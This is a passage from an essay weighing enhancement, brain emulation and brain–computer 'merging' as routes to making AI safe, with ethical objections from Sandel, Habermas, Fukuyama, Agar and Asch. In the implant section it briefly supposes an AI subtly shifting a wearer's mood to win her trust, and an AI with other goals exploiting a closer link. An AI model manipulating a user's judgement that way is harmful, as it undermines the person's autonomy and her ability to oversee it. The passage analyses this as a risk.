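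As with enhancement, invented figures show how developing uploads first could increase the total risk. Suppose again that AI built by ordinary humans carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, while the arrival of uploads carries a 10 per cent risk and AI built afterwards with their help carries a 15 per cent risk. Each of the last two risks is smaller than 20 per cent, but the chance of getting through both safely is 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for building AI straight away.

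In this example, emulation is worthwhile only if uploads cut the later risk below about 11 per cent. Uploads that were only a little better than humans at making AI safe would therefore leave everyone worse off. If uploads cut the later risk to 5 per cent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise to 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent.

*Superintelligence 27* lists several of Bostrom's reasons for thinking that uploads would help. Fast and numerous uploads would be less outmatched by a new AI than biological humans would be, so its arrival should be less of a shock and they might find it easier to control. The first project to develop emulation might also extend its lead over its rivals, and could then build AI with less pressure to hurry. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably lower the risk from the first transition, but that the total risk from both transitions was unclear.

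Eth agrees that the second transition would be more dangerous, and sees this as a reason to want uploads. He argues that if a team of brilliant, fast-thinking uploads could not make AI safe, biological humans would be even less likely to manage it. He is probably right, but this shows only that uploads would lower the second risk, and the calculation depends on how much. He also admits that a world full of uploads might be more competitive than ours, which could lead companies to neglect safeguards.

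The same calculation can include the danger from brain-inspired AI. Suppose that danger is 30 per cent and, in the favourable case, uploads cut the later risk to 5 per cent. A research programme that changes which technology arrives first would then have to produce uploads instead of brain-inspired AI about 65 per cent of the time just to match the original 20 per cent risk. In most of the scenarios that worry Bostrom, the odds of getting uploads would be lower than that.

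### What AI developers could take from unfinished emulations

The chance that brain emulation research leads to uploads depends partly on what happens along the way. A brain contains many kinds of cells, circuits and chemical signals, and scientists will understand some of them long before others. They will therefore have partial emulations well before a whole one.

AI developers might find partial results from brain emulation research very useful. A good account of how the brain learns from so few examples might be enough for them, even without an emulation of a particular person, and they could combine it with their existing methods. An emulation project that ran out of money after completing most of the work could therefore have made AI more capable without producing an emulated person to help control it. On this argument, most projects never finish, and the research does harm until it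 is nearly complete.

A project could find it hard to keep its discoveries secret, because emulating a human would probably take many years and a large staff, and people change jobs and talk to one another. Even if outsiders heard only that something had worked, they would know where to look.

Another option would be to copy the brain without trying to understand it. At the 2019 workshop, Sandberg and Randal Koene, who founded the emulation research group Carboncopies, concluded that emulation might not help AI developers much, since it depends more on reproducing what individual brain cells do than on understanding how the brain thinks. This would be a strong reply if researchers could go straight from scanning a brain to running a complete emulation. But they would first have to test their methods on smaller pieces of brain, and anyone with the same tools could make partial emulations.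 Researchers would also be tempted to look for general principles of how the brain works, because these could save a lot of computing power.

A project might instead leave out the processes by which the brain learns, since these are probably what AI developers would most want. But an upload without them could not form lasting memories or develop a new idea over several days. It might behave like the original person for only a minute or so and be no more help with alignment than existing AI systems. Leaving out the parts of the brain that could make AI more dangerous would therefore also remove most of what would make an upload useful.

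### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Nobody can record everything a living human brain does, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says scientists are much better at mapping structure than at recording function. It calls for new methods of inferring how brain tissue works from its structure and molecules. Researchers could take a shortcut and use machine learning to fill in the missing parts, training a program until the whole emulation did something useful or imitated human behaviour well enough to pass their tests.

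Many different mechanisms could pass the same tests. An emulation might behave just like the original person for half a minute, then slowly diverge from her because it learned from experience in a way no human does. The more of the brain the researchers replaced with such mechanisms, the less reason they would have to expect the emulation to have human values. They would also have shown AI developers how to turn an incomplete emulation into a more capable program.

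The 2025 report recommends testing how an emulation behaves in a body and how it responds to deliberate disturbance, as well as whether it predicts the activity of brain cells. Such tests could catch many errors in an emulated worm or fly. Checking an emulated person's loyalty to her friends or her response to great power would be harder, because the situations that matter most are ones the original never faced.

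### Maps of the brain's connections

Some people who fear that brain emulation research will advance AI still support mapping the connections between brain cells. They argue that a complete map would help alignment more than it would help AI developers. The cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of our learning and reasoning, seems to use similar circuits throughout. Scientists have studied these circuits in small samples for years, so a map of the whole brain might reveal little that would help build a more capable AI.

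Deeper parts of the brain contain many small, very different groups of cells, some of which seem to control basic drives such as hunger and the wish for company. Laboratories study these groups a few at a time, and a map could show which to study first. It might also help explain why people care about one another. Designers of brain-inspired AI could then try to give it similar motives. Companies have less commercial reason to work this out, because an AI can be very capable without being kind.

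This is a good argument for one kind of research, but not for projects that aim to emulate a whole person. A map of the brain's connections would not show how they change as someone learns, so it would not be enough to make an upload. Mapping still carries some risk, because the human cortex may contain useful features missing from the animal samples scientists know best. A map would not explain compassion by itself, but it might save researchers years of searching if they already had some idea of what to look for.

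### Computer security and open research

Even if uploads arrived first, they could be dangerous themselves. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the danger would depend largely on how easily people could steal computing power. If owners can protect their computers, anyone who wants to run a million uploads will have to pay for the computing power. If they can't, an upload or its controllers could break into other people's machines and fill them with copies, and the arrival of emulation would be much more likely to upset the balance of power between countries.

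Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, since slower computers would make its effects more gradual. This conflicts with Salamon's hope for a long lead, which depends on having enough computing power to run uploads hundreds or thousands of times faster than people. Eckersley and Sandberg would prefer the first uploads to arrive before anyone can do that. Slow uploads would give society more time to adjust, but alignment researchers would gain much less extra time to think.

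They suggested, more tentatively, that it might be safer to scan brains before scientists fully understood them. The world would then start with a larger population of uploads, so a few individuals might find it harder to dominate the rest. Scanning first might also reduce the spillover into AI, provided people could run an emulation without learning how the brain works.

Their advice on openness also depends on security. They think publishing the research and software would make emulation safer if the computers that run uploads can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if those computers are hopelessly insecure. They lean towards the first view and tentatively favour open research. But they are considering the dangers of emulation itself, and publishing everything would also give AI developers every partial emulation as soon as it worked and shorten the leading project's head start,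 which Salamon's plan relies on.

### What would have to be true

The argument for emulation was stronger when the alternative was an AI with no information about people. Current language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, and researchers can ask living people about their values without copying anyone's brain. An upload would therefore add less information about human values than it once seemed to. It could still have an advantage, because an AI can learn what people value without caring about it.

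An upload might not be easier to check than an AI, either. 80,000 Hours suggests that uploads could be easier to interpret because we have so much experience of human intelligence, but most of that experience is of how people behave, and people can lie. AI developers have spent years learning to inspect the inner workings of their models and to test them in many situations, and they would have to adapt these methods to something as complicated as a brain. The strongest reason to trust the upload would still be the original person's character, which might not survive an inaccurate copy or a thousand years inside a computer.

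Emulation would therefore help only if a faithful copy arrived before a dangerous superintelligence, and if partial emulations did not give AI developers what they needed to build one first. The uploads would need enough time and computing power to make real progress on alignment, and would have to reduce the danger from the second transition by more than their own arrival had added. *Superintelligence 27* lists beliefs that make promoting emulation more attractive, including pessimism about whether humans can control AI without help and an expectation that emulation and AI will arrive at about the same time.

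If AI is likely to come much earlier than emulation, as most forecasts suggest, the plan needs a long halt to AI development. A halt would also reduce the danger from partial emulations if it stopped companies from using them. But Benson-Tilsen expects emulation to take longer than genetic enhancement, so a halt long enough to produce uploads would probably also let a generation of enhanced children grow up. Those children could then work on alignment without anyone having to reproduce on a computer how the brain learns.

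## The view that people should merge with AI through brain implants

Uploading a person may be many decades away, but researchers have been putting electrodes into the brains of paralysed people since the 1990s. Some prominent figures in AI think later implants could protect humanity by connecting people to AI so closely that it cannot leave them behind or turn against them.

Elon Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 with this in mind. He thinks people communicate too slowly to matter to a superintelligence. MuskWiki's *Human–AI symbiosis* quotes a 2024 interview in which he put a person's output, averaged over a day, at less than one bit per second. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) He says that for a fast AI, talking to a human is "like talking to a tree". According to MuskWiki, his long-term aim is a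 closer partnership with AI through faster communication. He has also testified in court that Neuralink's long-term goal is AI safety, according to AIChief's *Neuralink's Long-Term Goal*.

Musk expects the AI to serve its user because of an analogy with the brain. The cortex is far more intelligent than the older parts that produce hunger and fear, yet it spends much of its time serving them. He hopes AI could become a third layer that serves the other two.

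Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that two species that both want to dominate the planet will conflict, so humans and AI should become one team. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones and social media feeds were steering what people did and felt. He said it could involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. The Nation (2026) contrasts the essay with his statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not replace them. Altman might see no contradiction, because people who favour merging see it as a way to avoid being replaced.

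Ray Kurzweil treats merging more as a forecast than as a defence. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045. He expects tiny machines in the brain's blood vessels to link the cortex to remote computers, so that AI becomes an extension of each person's mind.

Some supporters also see no acceptable alternative. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits on AI would require extraordinary surveillance and coercion, and that unless people merge with machines to some degree, they will struggle to keep their grasp on the world.

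### How an implant works

Brain cells signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough to the cell. Silverman explains in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink's surgical robot inserts flexible threads fitted with electrodes into the brain, and a small device set into the skull collects the signals. The threads go into the area that controls the hands and arms.

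Software called a decoder then learns which patterns of pulses go with which intended movements. When the participant tries to move a hand that no longer responds, the decoder estimates the intended direction and speed and moves a cursor to match. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French summary of the company's own announcements, after a few minutes participants stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

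A speech implant records activity in the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and voice box. Its decoder estimates which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely words.

These devices restore a lost function. The brain still produces the command, and the implant carries it past the damaged nerves. An implant that gave a healthy person a better memory or a direct grasp of an AI's reasoning would have no existing signal to carry. Engineers would have to write new information into the brain, and nobody knows how the brain encodes such information.

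Writing signals into the nervous system has proved difficult even where the neural code is partly understood. Early retinal implants stimulated cells at the back of the eye to restore sight, but *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that all the patients remained legally blind. The main companies went out of business and left people with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Frank Holz and colleagues reported in 2025 that 26 of 32 people with advanced macular degeneration could see meaningfully better after a year with a newer implant. But that implant only partly restores a sense the brain could already process.

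Skills would be even harder to transfer. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a pattern of activity copied from a pianist's brain would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles and sense of touch. Stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether implants could ever write facts or abstract ideas directly.

### Human trials by late 2026

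Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the shoulders down, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. Many of the implant's electrode threads soon pulled out of his brain, and he lost some control of the computer cursor until the company adjusted its software. Neuralink says that its later fixes gave better signals in 18 of the next 20 participants and that the device has caused no serious harm.

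Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November, when American regulators allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the trial will enrol people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Neuralink did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last, and the implant is still experimental.

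Neuralink says its best users control a cursor at more than 10 bits per second, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person using a mouse. It also says some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. These figures come from its most successful users, so they are weak evidence of how a typical patient would do. Neuralink also says it is training decoders on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*.

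University teams have published more detailed results on speech. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues decoded a woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, compared with roughly 150 in ordinary conversation. With a large vocabulary, the system got about one word in four wrong. The following year Nicholas Card and colleagues reported 97.5 per cent accuracy for a man with ALS, at about 32 words a minute. He used the system for months to talk with family and friends.

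Other companies are trying to avoid open brain surgery. Synchron passes its device through a blood vessel, which is less invasive but gives a coarser signal. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which raised about $250 million in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). It plans to connect with brain cells through molecules and ultrasound, without putting implants into brain tissue, as NR Times' *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain-computer interface startup* reports. That would make the technology far more attractive to healthy people if it worked, but the company has not yet announced a working product.

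Musk says healthy people could have implants by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. He also promised high-volume production of the devices in 2026, but Neuralink added perhaps a dozen participants that year.

### Whether communication is the bottleneck

Musk's figure of less than one bit per second is about right but misleading. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day, at about five bits a word, produces 80,000 bits, or 0.93 bits per second averaged over 24 hours. The average is low because people spend most of the day asleep, listening or silent, and an implant would not give them more to say.

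The rate is much higher while people are speaking. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, compared recordings in 17 languages and found an average of about 39 bits per second, which they calculated by multiplying the information in each syllable by the number of syllables spoken per second. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, languages range from about five to eight bits per syllable, and those that carry more information per syllable tend to be spoken more slowly.

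Zheng and Meister get a lower figure because they discount whatever the audience could have predicted. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit for someone who knows the preceding text. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second, which is about 10 bits per second. On the same basis, clear speech at 160 words a minute carries about 13. The figure of 39 bits per second was calculated with a much smaller discount for predictability, so it does not mean that talking is four times as informative as typing.

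More generally, Zheng and Meister measure how quickly people make choices that affect the task they are doing. The exact force of a keystroke does not count, because it doesn't change the text. Most of the rates below are theirs. The last two come from applying their figure of one bit per letter to the implant speeds given above.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits | 5 |
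| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Typing through a Neuralink implant | 3 |
| Speaking through Willett's implant | 5 |

The best evidence against Musk's view comes from solving a Rubik's cube. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A champion studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it, which means he took in about 12 bits per second while his hands had almost nothing to do. If slow fingers were what limited him, he should have taken in the cube much faster than he could solve it, but the two stages took similar lengths of time.

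Many people feel that their thoughts are far richer than anything they can say. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion" and suspect that people mistake the many things they could think next for things they are already thinking. Someone who pictures a tiger may feel that the image is complete but be unable to say how many stripes the tiger has. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that his brain would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits per second.

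This goes a little further than the evidence. As Jiang notes, all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out faster thought that never reaches the muscles. Implants may eventually resolve the question. Neuralink's best users now match people using a mouse with a healthy hand, but their devices record from only about a thousand points in a brain with tens of billions of cells. If much better implants still leave people at around 10 bits per second, Musk's argument will look very weak.

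Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics and so has a commercial interest, accepts that people decide slowly. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate even though the plate has only a few characters. He also argues that patients want to see a face or move an arm themselves, and would not be satisfied with a spoken description or a robot that does it for them. These are good reasons to build implants with many electrodes for patients, but they do not show that a healthy person would think or decide any faster.

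The gain from a faster link also depends on how much of a person's time is spent communicating. If someone takes nine seconds to decide what an AI should do and one second to tell it, an instantaneous implant would cut the total from ten seconds to nine. Information coming back from the AI would face a similar limit, since speed-readers already take in words faster than they can properly understand them. Musk also compares humans with machines that communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second. A person communicating at 10 bits per second is a hundred billion times slower, and would still be a billion times slower with an implant that made her a hundred times faster.

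### Whether a link would make AI safe

Even a perfect link between a brain and an AI would not change the AI's goals. People with implants could perhaps correct an AI more often, or convey preferences that they find hard to put into words, which would help if the AI already aimed to do what they wanted. An AI with other goals would only gain a better understanding of its users.

Musk's analogy with the brain does not fill this gap. The cortex helps satisfy hunger because both evolved in the same body, and a cortex that didn't respond to hunger would starve with the rest of that body. A superintelligence in a data centre would not need any particular person's brain to survive. Its designers could try to make it depend on human approval, but its safety would then come from that design rather than from the implants, and people could give their approval almost as well with a keyboard.

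The human half of a merged mind might also stop being useful. In 2005 two amateur chess players with ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters who also used computers. For some years a good player and a program together could beat the program alone. Programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little and may make the moves worse. Similarly, a firm that waited for its merged employees to approve each decision would be slower than a rival that let its AI act alone, and the employees would have to justify the delay.

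Supporters can reply that governments could require human approval, and that a slow person with a veto is better than nobody. That is true, but such a rule would protect people with or without implants. A report on a 2024 workshop held by the Foresight Institute, which itself funds neurotechnology, called implants an "expensive, time-consuming, and high-risk pathway" to aligning AI.

### Hacking and influence

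Other people, and perhaps an AI, could also hack an implant. In 2017 American regulators announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because an attacker nearby could have changed their settings. Someone who took over an implant that only reads the brain could spy on its wearer or send false commands to her computer. They could do more harm through an implant that stimulates the brain, and merging would require one because the AI has to be able to send signals back to the brain.

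Doctors already know that brain stimulation can alter a person's judgement. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient whose stimulator relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. He could move but not manage his own affairs when it was on, and was rational but bedridden when it was off. Doctors switched it off to ask him what he wanted, and he chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with it on. In his case everyone could see the change and knew its cause. If an AI slightly shifted someone's mood while she was considering whether to trust it, she might not notice.

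Implants that only read brain activity can also pick up more than people mean to share. Jiang warns that better ones could detect words someone has considered and rejected, or an emotion they have not expressed. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying, and could sometimes detect numbers as the volunteers silently counted shapes on a screen. The team also tested a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the user thought of an unusual password.

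Jiang thinks a decoded thought should count as communication only once the wearer has selected and confirmed it. This would protect the wearer but limit the link to the speed at which she can decide. The obvious way to speed it up is to let software guess what she intends. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) anticipates AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. If such a system usually guessed well, its wearer might stop checking, and she could eventually find it hard to tell which of her decisions had started with her.

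### Schneider's objection

The American philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that people who merged with AI to survive might not survive the merger. In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, she considers someone who gradually replaces or supplements parts of their brain with artificial ones until most of their thinking happens outside the original tissue. If a person is essentially a living brain, that person would cease to exist at some point in the process. Many transhumanists say that a person is a pattern of information, which could continue in another material. Schneider replies that radical enhancement changes the pattern too, and that transhumanists need to explain which changes a person can survive.

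Kurzweil answers that the change would be gradual, much as the body constantly replaces its own material. But the body replaces material with roughly the same thing, whereas enhancement is meant to produce something different. A series of small changes can still end a person's existence, even if nobody can say which change did it. Schneider adds that we do not know whether artificial parts can support consciousness. If they cannot, the merged being might go on talking and working after it had stopped being conscious.

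Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* similarly argues that even the future Altman hopes for would involve the complete disappearance of the human species. Altman could answer that descendants who grew out of us by choice are not victims. Schneider's objection is harder to answer this way because it concerns the people who agreed to the procedure.

It does not apply to Arbaugh, whose implant reads signals from his brain without replacing any of it. But he still thinks at human speed. To keep up with a superintelligence, he would need artificial components to do nearly all the thinking, and it is unclear whether he, rather than those components, would be keeping up.

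## The objection to treating human beings as the problem to be engineered away

Plans to enhance people, upload them or merge them with AI all treat human limits, such as a short life or a slow brain, as problems to fix. Some critics object to this starting point. They include secular philosophers, disabled scholars and the Catholic Church, who disagree with one another about religion, politics and abortion. Few of their arguments apply to every technology that transhumanists want. For example, a good reason not to design children may not be a reason to stop a seventy-year-old from taking a drug that slows ageing.

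### Life as a gift

Sandel, who sat on the same presidential council on bioethics as Kass, wants parents to have less control over their children's traits. In *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, he warns that enhancement would also give people too much control over themselves. He calls this "hyper-agency" and describes it as "a Promethean aspiration to remake nature" to suit our desires. He thinks it is a greater danger than the one in the common complaint that enhancement makes effort pointless, as when an athlete wins a race because of a drug.

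Sandel's argument begins with the fact that nobody fully earns their talents. A concert pianist may have practised for decades, but she did not choose the hands and ear she was born with. Sandel thinks people who remember this are humbler about their success and readier to help the unlucky. If parents could buy talents for their children, he expects people would come to see talent as something its owner deserves credit for. The blog Times and Seasons quotes his prediction that those at the bottom of society would then seem "simply unfit, and thus worthy of eugenic repair". He also values what parents learn from loving a child they did not choose. He does not object to medicine, because healing a sick child restores her natural abilities rather than trying to improve on them.

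Kamm (2005), in *Is There a Problem with Enhancement?*, doubted that people who want enhancement usually want mastery. A doctor who takes a memory drug may only want to remember her patients' names. Kamm also argued that a bad motive does not make an act wrong. A surgeon who operates because he enjoys feeling powerful should still operate. And she denied that people owe nature deference, since cancer cells and tornadoes are natural.

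Sandel answered in his 2007 book *The Case Against Perfection* that he was worried more about a habit of mind spreading through society than about anyone's private motives. Kurtulmuş considers Kamm's objections forceful and asks what, if anything, is worth keeping after this exchange (*Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, 2018). Sandel's answer turns much of his case into a prediction about how people will behave, and there is little evidence for it. Susan Golombok and her colleagues found that parents who conceived through IVF or with donated eggs or sperm were at least as warm towards their children as other parents. But those parents chose very little about their children's traits, so the finding is only mildly reassuring.

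Other critics point out that a talent can be undeserved without being a gift. Someone who thinks her good memory is mostly luck has the same reason to share what it earns her, whether or not she improves it further. The legal scholar John Danaher accepts that solidarity is valuable but warns against overvaluing it. Kamm ended a longer version of her reply, *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?* (2006), with the worry that the designers would lack imagination. Most people know how to value only a few kinds of good quality, so parents choosing from a list might all pick much the same traits for their children.

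Sandel's argument is mainly about choosing children's traits, where Kamm's worry strengthens it. The argument is much weaker against a healthy adult's wish to go on living, because she can be grateful for her life and still want more of it.

### The author of one's own life

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned with the child than with the parents. In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, he argued that people can treat one another as equals only if nobody is another person's product. Every child so far has started life with genes that no one picked. If parents picked some of their daughter's genes to suit their own plans, she would find their intentions in her own body. Habermas thought she might no longer be able to see herself as the undivided author of her life.

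Parents already shape their children through religion, schooling and piano lessons. Habermas thought genetic enhancement was different because a child cannot argue with it. A teenager can give up the piano and tell her parents why, but she cannot give up a gene they chose for her, and they never had to persuade her to accept it. He allowed genetic changes that prevent severe disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would agree. He thought they could not assume this about talents, because he doubted that they could know whether even a good memory would be a blessing in the life their child went on to lead.

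The contrast with upbringing is weaker than he supposed. People cannot undo their first language or the effects of hunger in infancy, and they had no say in either as small children. Genes only change the odds of developing complicated traits such as musical ability, and a girl whose parents selected for that ability can still give up the piano. A child whose genes came about by chance did not choose them either. If she can become the author of her life, it is unclear why a child whose parents had improved her genes could not, particularly if higher intelligence gave her more careers to choose from.

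Habermas could answer that depending on another person's will is worse than depending on luck. Most people would feel differently about breaking a leg if a neighbour had pushed them than if they had slipped on ice. This is a strong objection to parents selecting for obedience or trying to produce a tennis champion. It is much weaker against parents choosing better health or a quicker mind, which would help with almost any plan the child might make.

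The objection applies most clearly to gene editing. Parents who select an embryo choose which combination of genes becomes a child, but they don't edit the genes. The objection doesn't apply to adults who enhance themselves, because they are carrying out their own plans. An owner who edited an upload's personality before switching it on would have far more control over it than any parent has over a child.

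A state that produced clever children to solve alignment would openly violate Habermas's principle. Benson-Tilsen avoids this by leaving the choice to parents, whom he expects to want good lives for their children. But his main public argument for the technology is what those children might do for everybody else, and some of them may grow up feeling that they are expected to do it.

### Equal rights and a shared nature

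In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that equal rights depend on a nature that all humans share. People differ in strength, beauty and intelligence, but Fukuyama thought an essential human quality should remain when all such differences are set aside. He called this quality Factor X, and thought it consisted of reason, language and emotion working together, not any one of them alone. If some people altered that combination in themselves, they might claim superior rights, and everyone else could no longer object that all humans share the same nature.

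Two years later, when *Foreign Policy* asked several writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, Fukuyama chose transhumanism. He added that good and bad qualities are closely connected, so people who could never feel jealous might also be unable to love.

Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, distinguished two fears that critics often treat as one: that being posthuman would be degrading in itself, and that posthumans would threaten ordinary people. He answered the first by arguing that dignity lies in what we are and could become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin" (quoted in First Things' *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”*, which criticises him). He added that people already owe much of what they are to technology and society, and that a hunter-gatherer might think of us as posthuman. He answered the second by noting that people of very different abilities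 already live under the same laws.

The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects to a related essay in which Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's account of dignity. It says Bostrom ignored Kolnai's warnings against the sort of world Bostrom was recommending, and Kolnai's uncertainty about what dignity is ultimately based on. The second objection is important because Bostrom needs some reason why a being with ten times the intelligence would not have ten times the dignity.

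Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that anyone who can reason about how to act and answer to others for it is a person, and that all persons have the same moral status. Similarly, everyone above the voting age gets one vote, even though a sixty-year-old has had much longer to think about politics than a twenty-year-old. On this view, enhanced people would have the same basic rights as anyone else, and ordinary people would keep theirs, since they could still reason as well as before.

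Babies and some people with severe brain damage cannot reason about how to act, so it is harder to justify protecting them on Buchanan's view than on Fukuyama's, which is based on shared human nature. There might also be a second threshold of moral status above ours. Most people think they matter more than mice because they can do things that mice cannot imagine, and a posthuman might say the same about us. The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in 2013 that beings with a higher moral status than ours are possible, and that this is a good reason not to create any.

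Fukuyama's argument is about changes so large that the people who had them would no longer have much in common with anyone else. It doesn't apply to a treatment for ageing that everyone can have, and it barely applies to a gain of 30 IQ points, since millions of people already differ by that much and still have equal rights. Buchanan gives a good reply to the claim that radically enhanced people would deserve more rights, but they might still use their power to take them.

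### What radical enhancement might cost

Agar, who is not a bioconservative, defended parents' freedom to enhance their children in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004). In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he still accepted moderate enhancement but argued against radical enhancement, meaning changes that would take people's abilities far beyond anything humans can do now.

Agar thinks many things are valuable to people because of the kind of beings people are. Someone who trains for a year to run a marathon in under four hours values the struggle as well as the result. Legs that could cover the distance in ten minutes would be useful, but the race would mean nothing to her. Agar also thinks people care about stories and achievements partly because they can imagine being in the other person's place, and that they could not do this with a being whose abilities were far greater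 than their own.

Agar accepts that greater abilities can be very useful, but he would often rather put them in tools. Astronomers can use a telescope without having one built into their eyes. This part of his argument favours AI over enhancement for jobs such as finding a cure for cancer, provided the AI is safe. It helps less with alignment, where people are unsure about the tool itself.

The usual reply, which Bostrom makes in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, compares radical enhancement to growing up. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that losing an old interest is always a loss. But a child of eight can look at her parents and see roughly what she will become, and nobody can do that with a posthuman. Even if posthumans were glad they had changed, that would not be enough to justify the change, since people who join cults are often glad too.

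Agar also expects people with thousand-year lives to become timid. A journey with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death shortens life expectancy by about a day and a half for someone who has 40 years left, and by more than five weeks for someone who has 1,000. That might make people give up mountaineering and perhaps driving. But twenty-year-olds today have far more years to lose than eighty-year-olds, and they take more risks.

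His argument is strongest against the larger ambitions of transhumanism, such as merging with an AI that does most of the thinking, or running as an upload a thousand times faster than one's friends. It is weaker against modest enhancement, since a person somewhat more intelligent than Einstein would probably still enjoy chess and gossip. Because the argument is about what is good for the person considering enhancement, it gives her a reason to refuse the radical kind but does not by itself give anyone else a reason to forbid it.

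### What selection tells disabled people

Adrienne Asch, an American bioethicist who had been blind since infancy, supported abortion rights but objected to the way doctors used prenatal tests. A woman who does not want to be pregnant would end the pregnancy whatever the child was like, but a woman who wants a baby and ends the pregnancy after a test for disability has rejected this particular child. Asch thought the parents were letting a single trait stand for a whole person about whom they knew almost nothing else.

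She and other disability scholars drew two conclusions. One, which philosophers call the expressivist objection, is that routine selection sends disabled people the message that it would have been better if someone else had been born in their place. The other is that parents and doctors overestimate how bad a disabled life is, and blame the body for much of the difficulty that other people cause. For example, the same man in a wheelchair who cannot get into a library with steps can get into one with a ramp.

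Some evidence suggests that outsiders misjudge these lives. In 2011 Brian Skotko and his colleagues published a survey of 284 people with Down's syndrome in the United States, and nearly 99 per cent said they were happy with their lives. The researchers recruited the respondents through support organisations, so they were probably better off than average, but few groups would score so highly.

Critics of the expressivist objection reply that a choice can have many motives. Parents may worry about money, or about who will look after the child after they die, without having a low opinion of disabled people. Women take folic acid in pregnancy to prevent spina bifida, and hardly anyone thinks this insults people with the condition. Asch's supporters can reply that folic acid helps whichever child is on the way, whereas selection determines who will exist. This difference also means that the objection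 does not apply to treatments for living people, such as a blind adult who wants to see.

Respect for disabled people has not obviously declined as prenatal testing has spread. The United States passed its main disability rights law in 1990, when these tests were already routine for older mothers. Asch wanted doctors to tell parents what life with the condition is like and to stop treating abortion as the expected response, but she did not ask for a ban on testing. Her argument becomes more relevant as embryo selection moves from serious disease to intelligence, because ranking embryos by expected IQ implies a negative judgement of the roughly half of people whose IQs are below average.

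### Eugenics and the TESCREAL label

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Supporters of the eugenics movement of the last century wanted to improve the human stock by deciding who should have children. Transhumanists usually reply that the state's use of force and false beliefs about race made the movement evil, and that a parent who freely chooses an embryo has nothing to do with either.

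The reply that enhancement would be voluntary is a good one, since forced sterilisation is a far worse wrong than an unwise choice at a clinic. But eugenicists also ranked people by their worth, which someone can do without forcing anybody. Free choices can also have very uniform results. Denmark has offered screening for Down's syndrome to every pregnant woman since 2004, and more than 95 per cent of those who receive a diagnosis end the pregnancy, though no official tells them to. If schools and employers came to expect enhanced children, parents might find it just as hard to refuse a test for intelligence.

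The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres have extended the charge to AI. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, says they coined the label in 2023 from the initials of seven schools of thought. The first is transhumanism, and the second is extropianism, the version of it that More and Bell launched with their magazine. Singularitarians believe that an intelligence explosion is coming and that people should try to bring it about or steer it. Modern cosmists look forward to spreading through space and merging with machines. Rationalists, a community centred on LessWrong, try to reason better. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists think improving the far future is among our most important moral duties.

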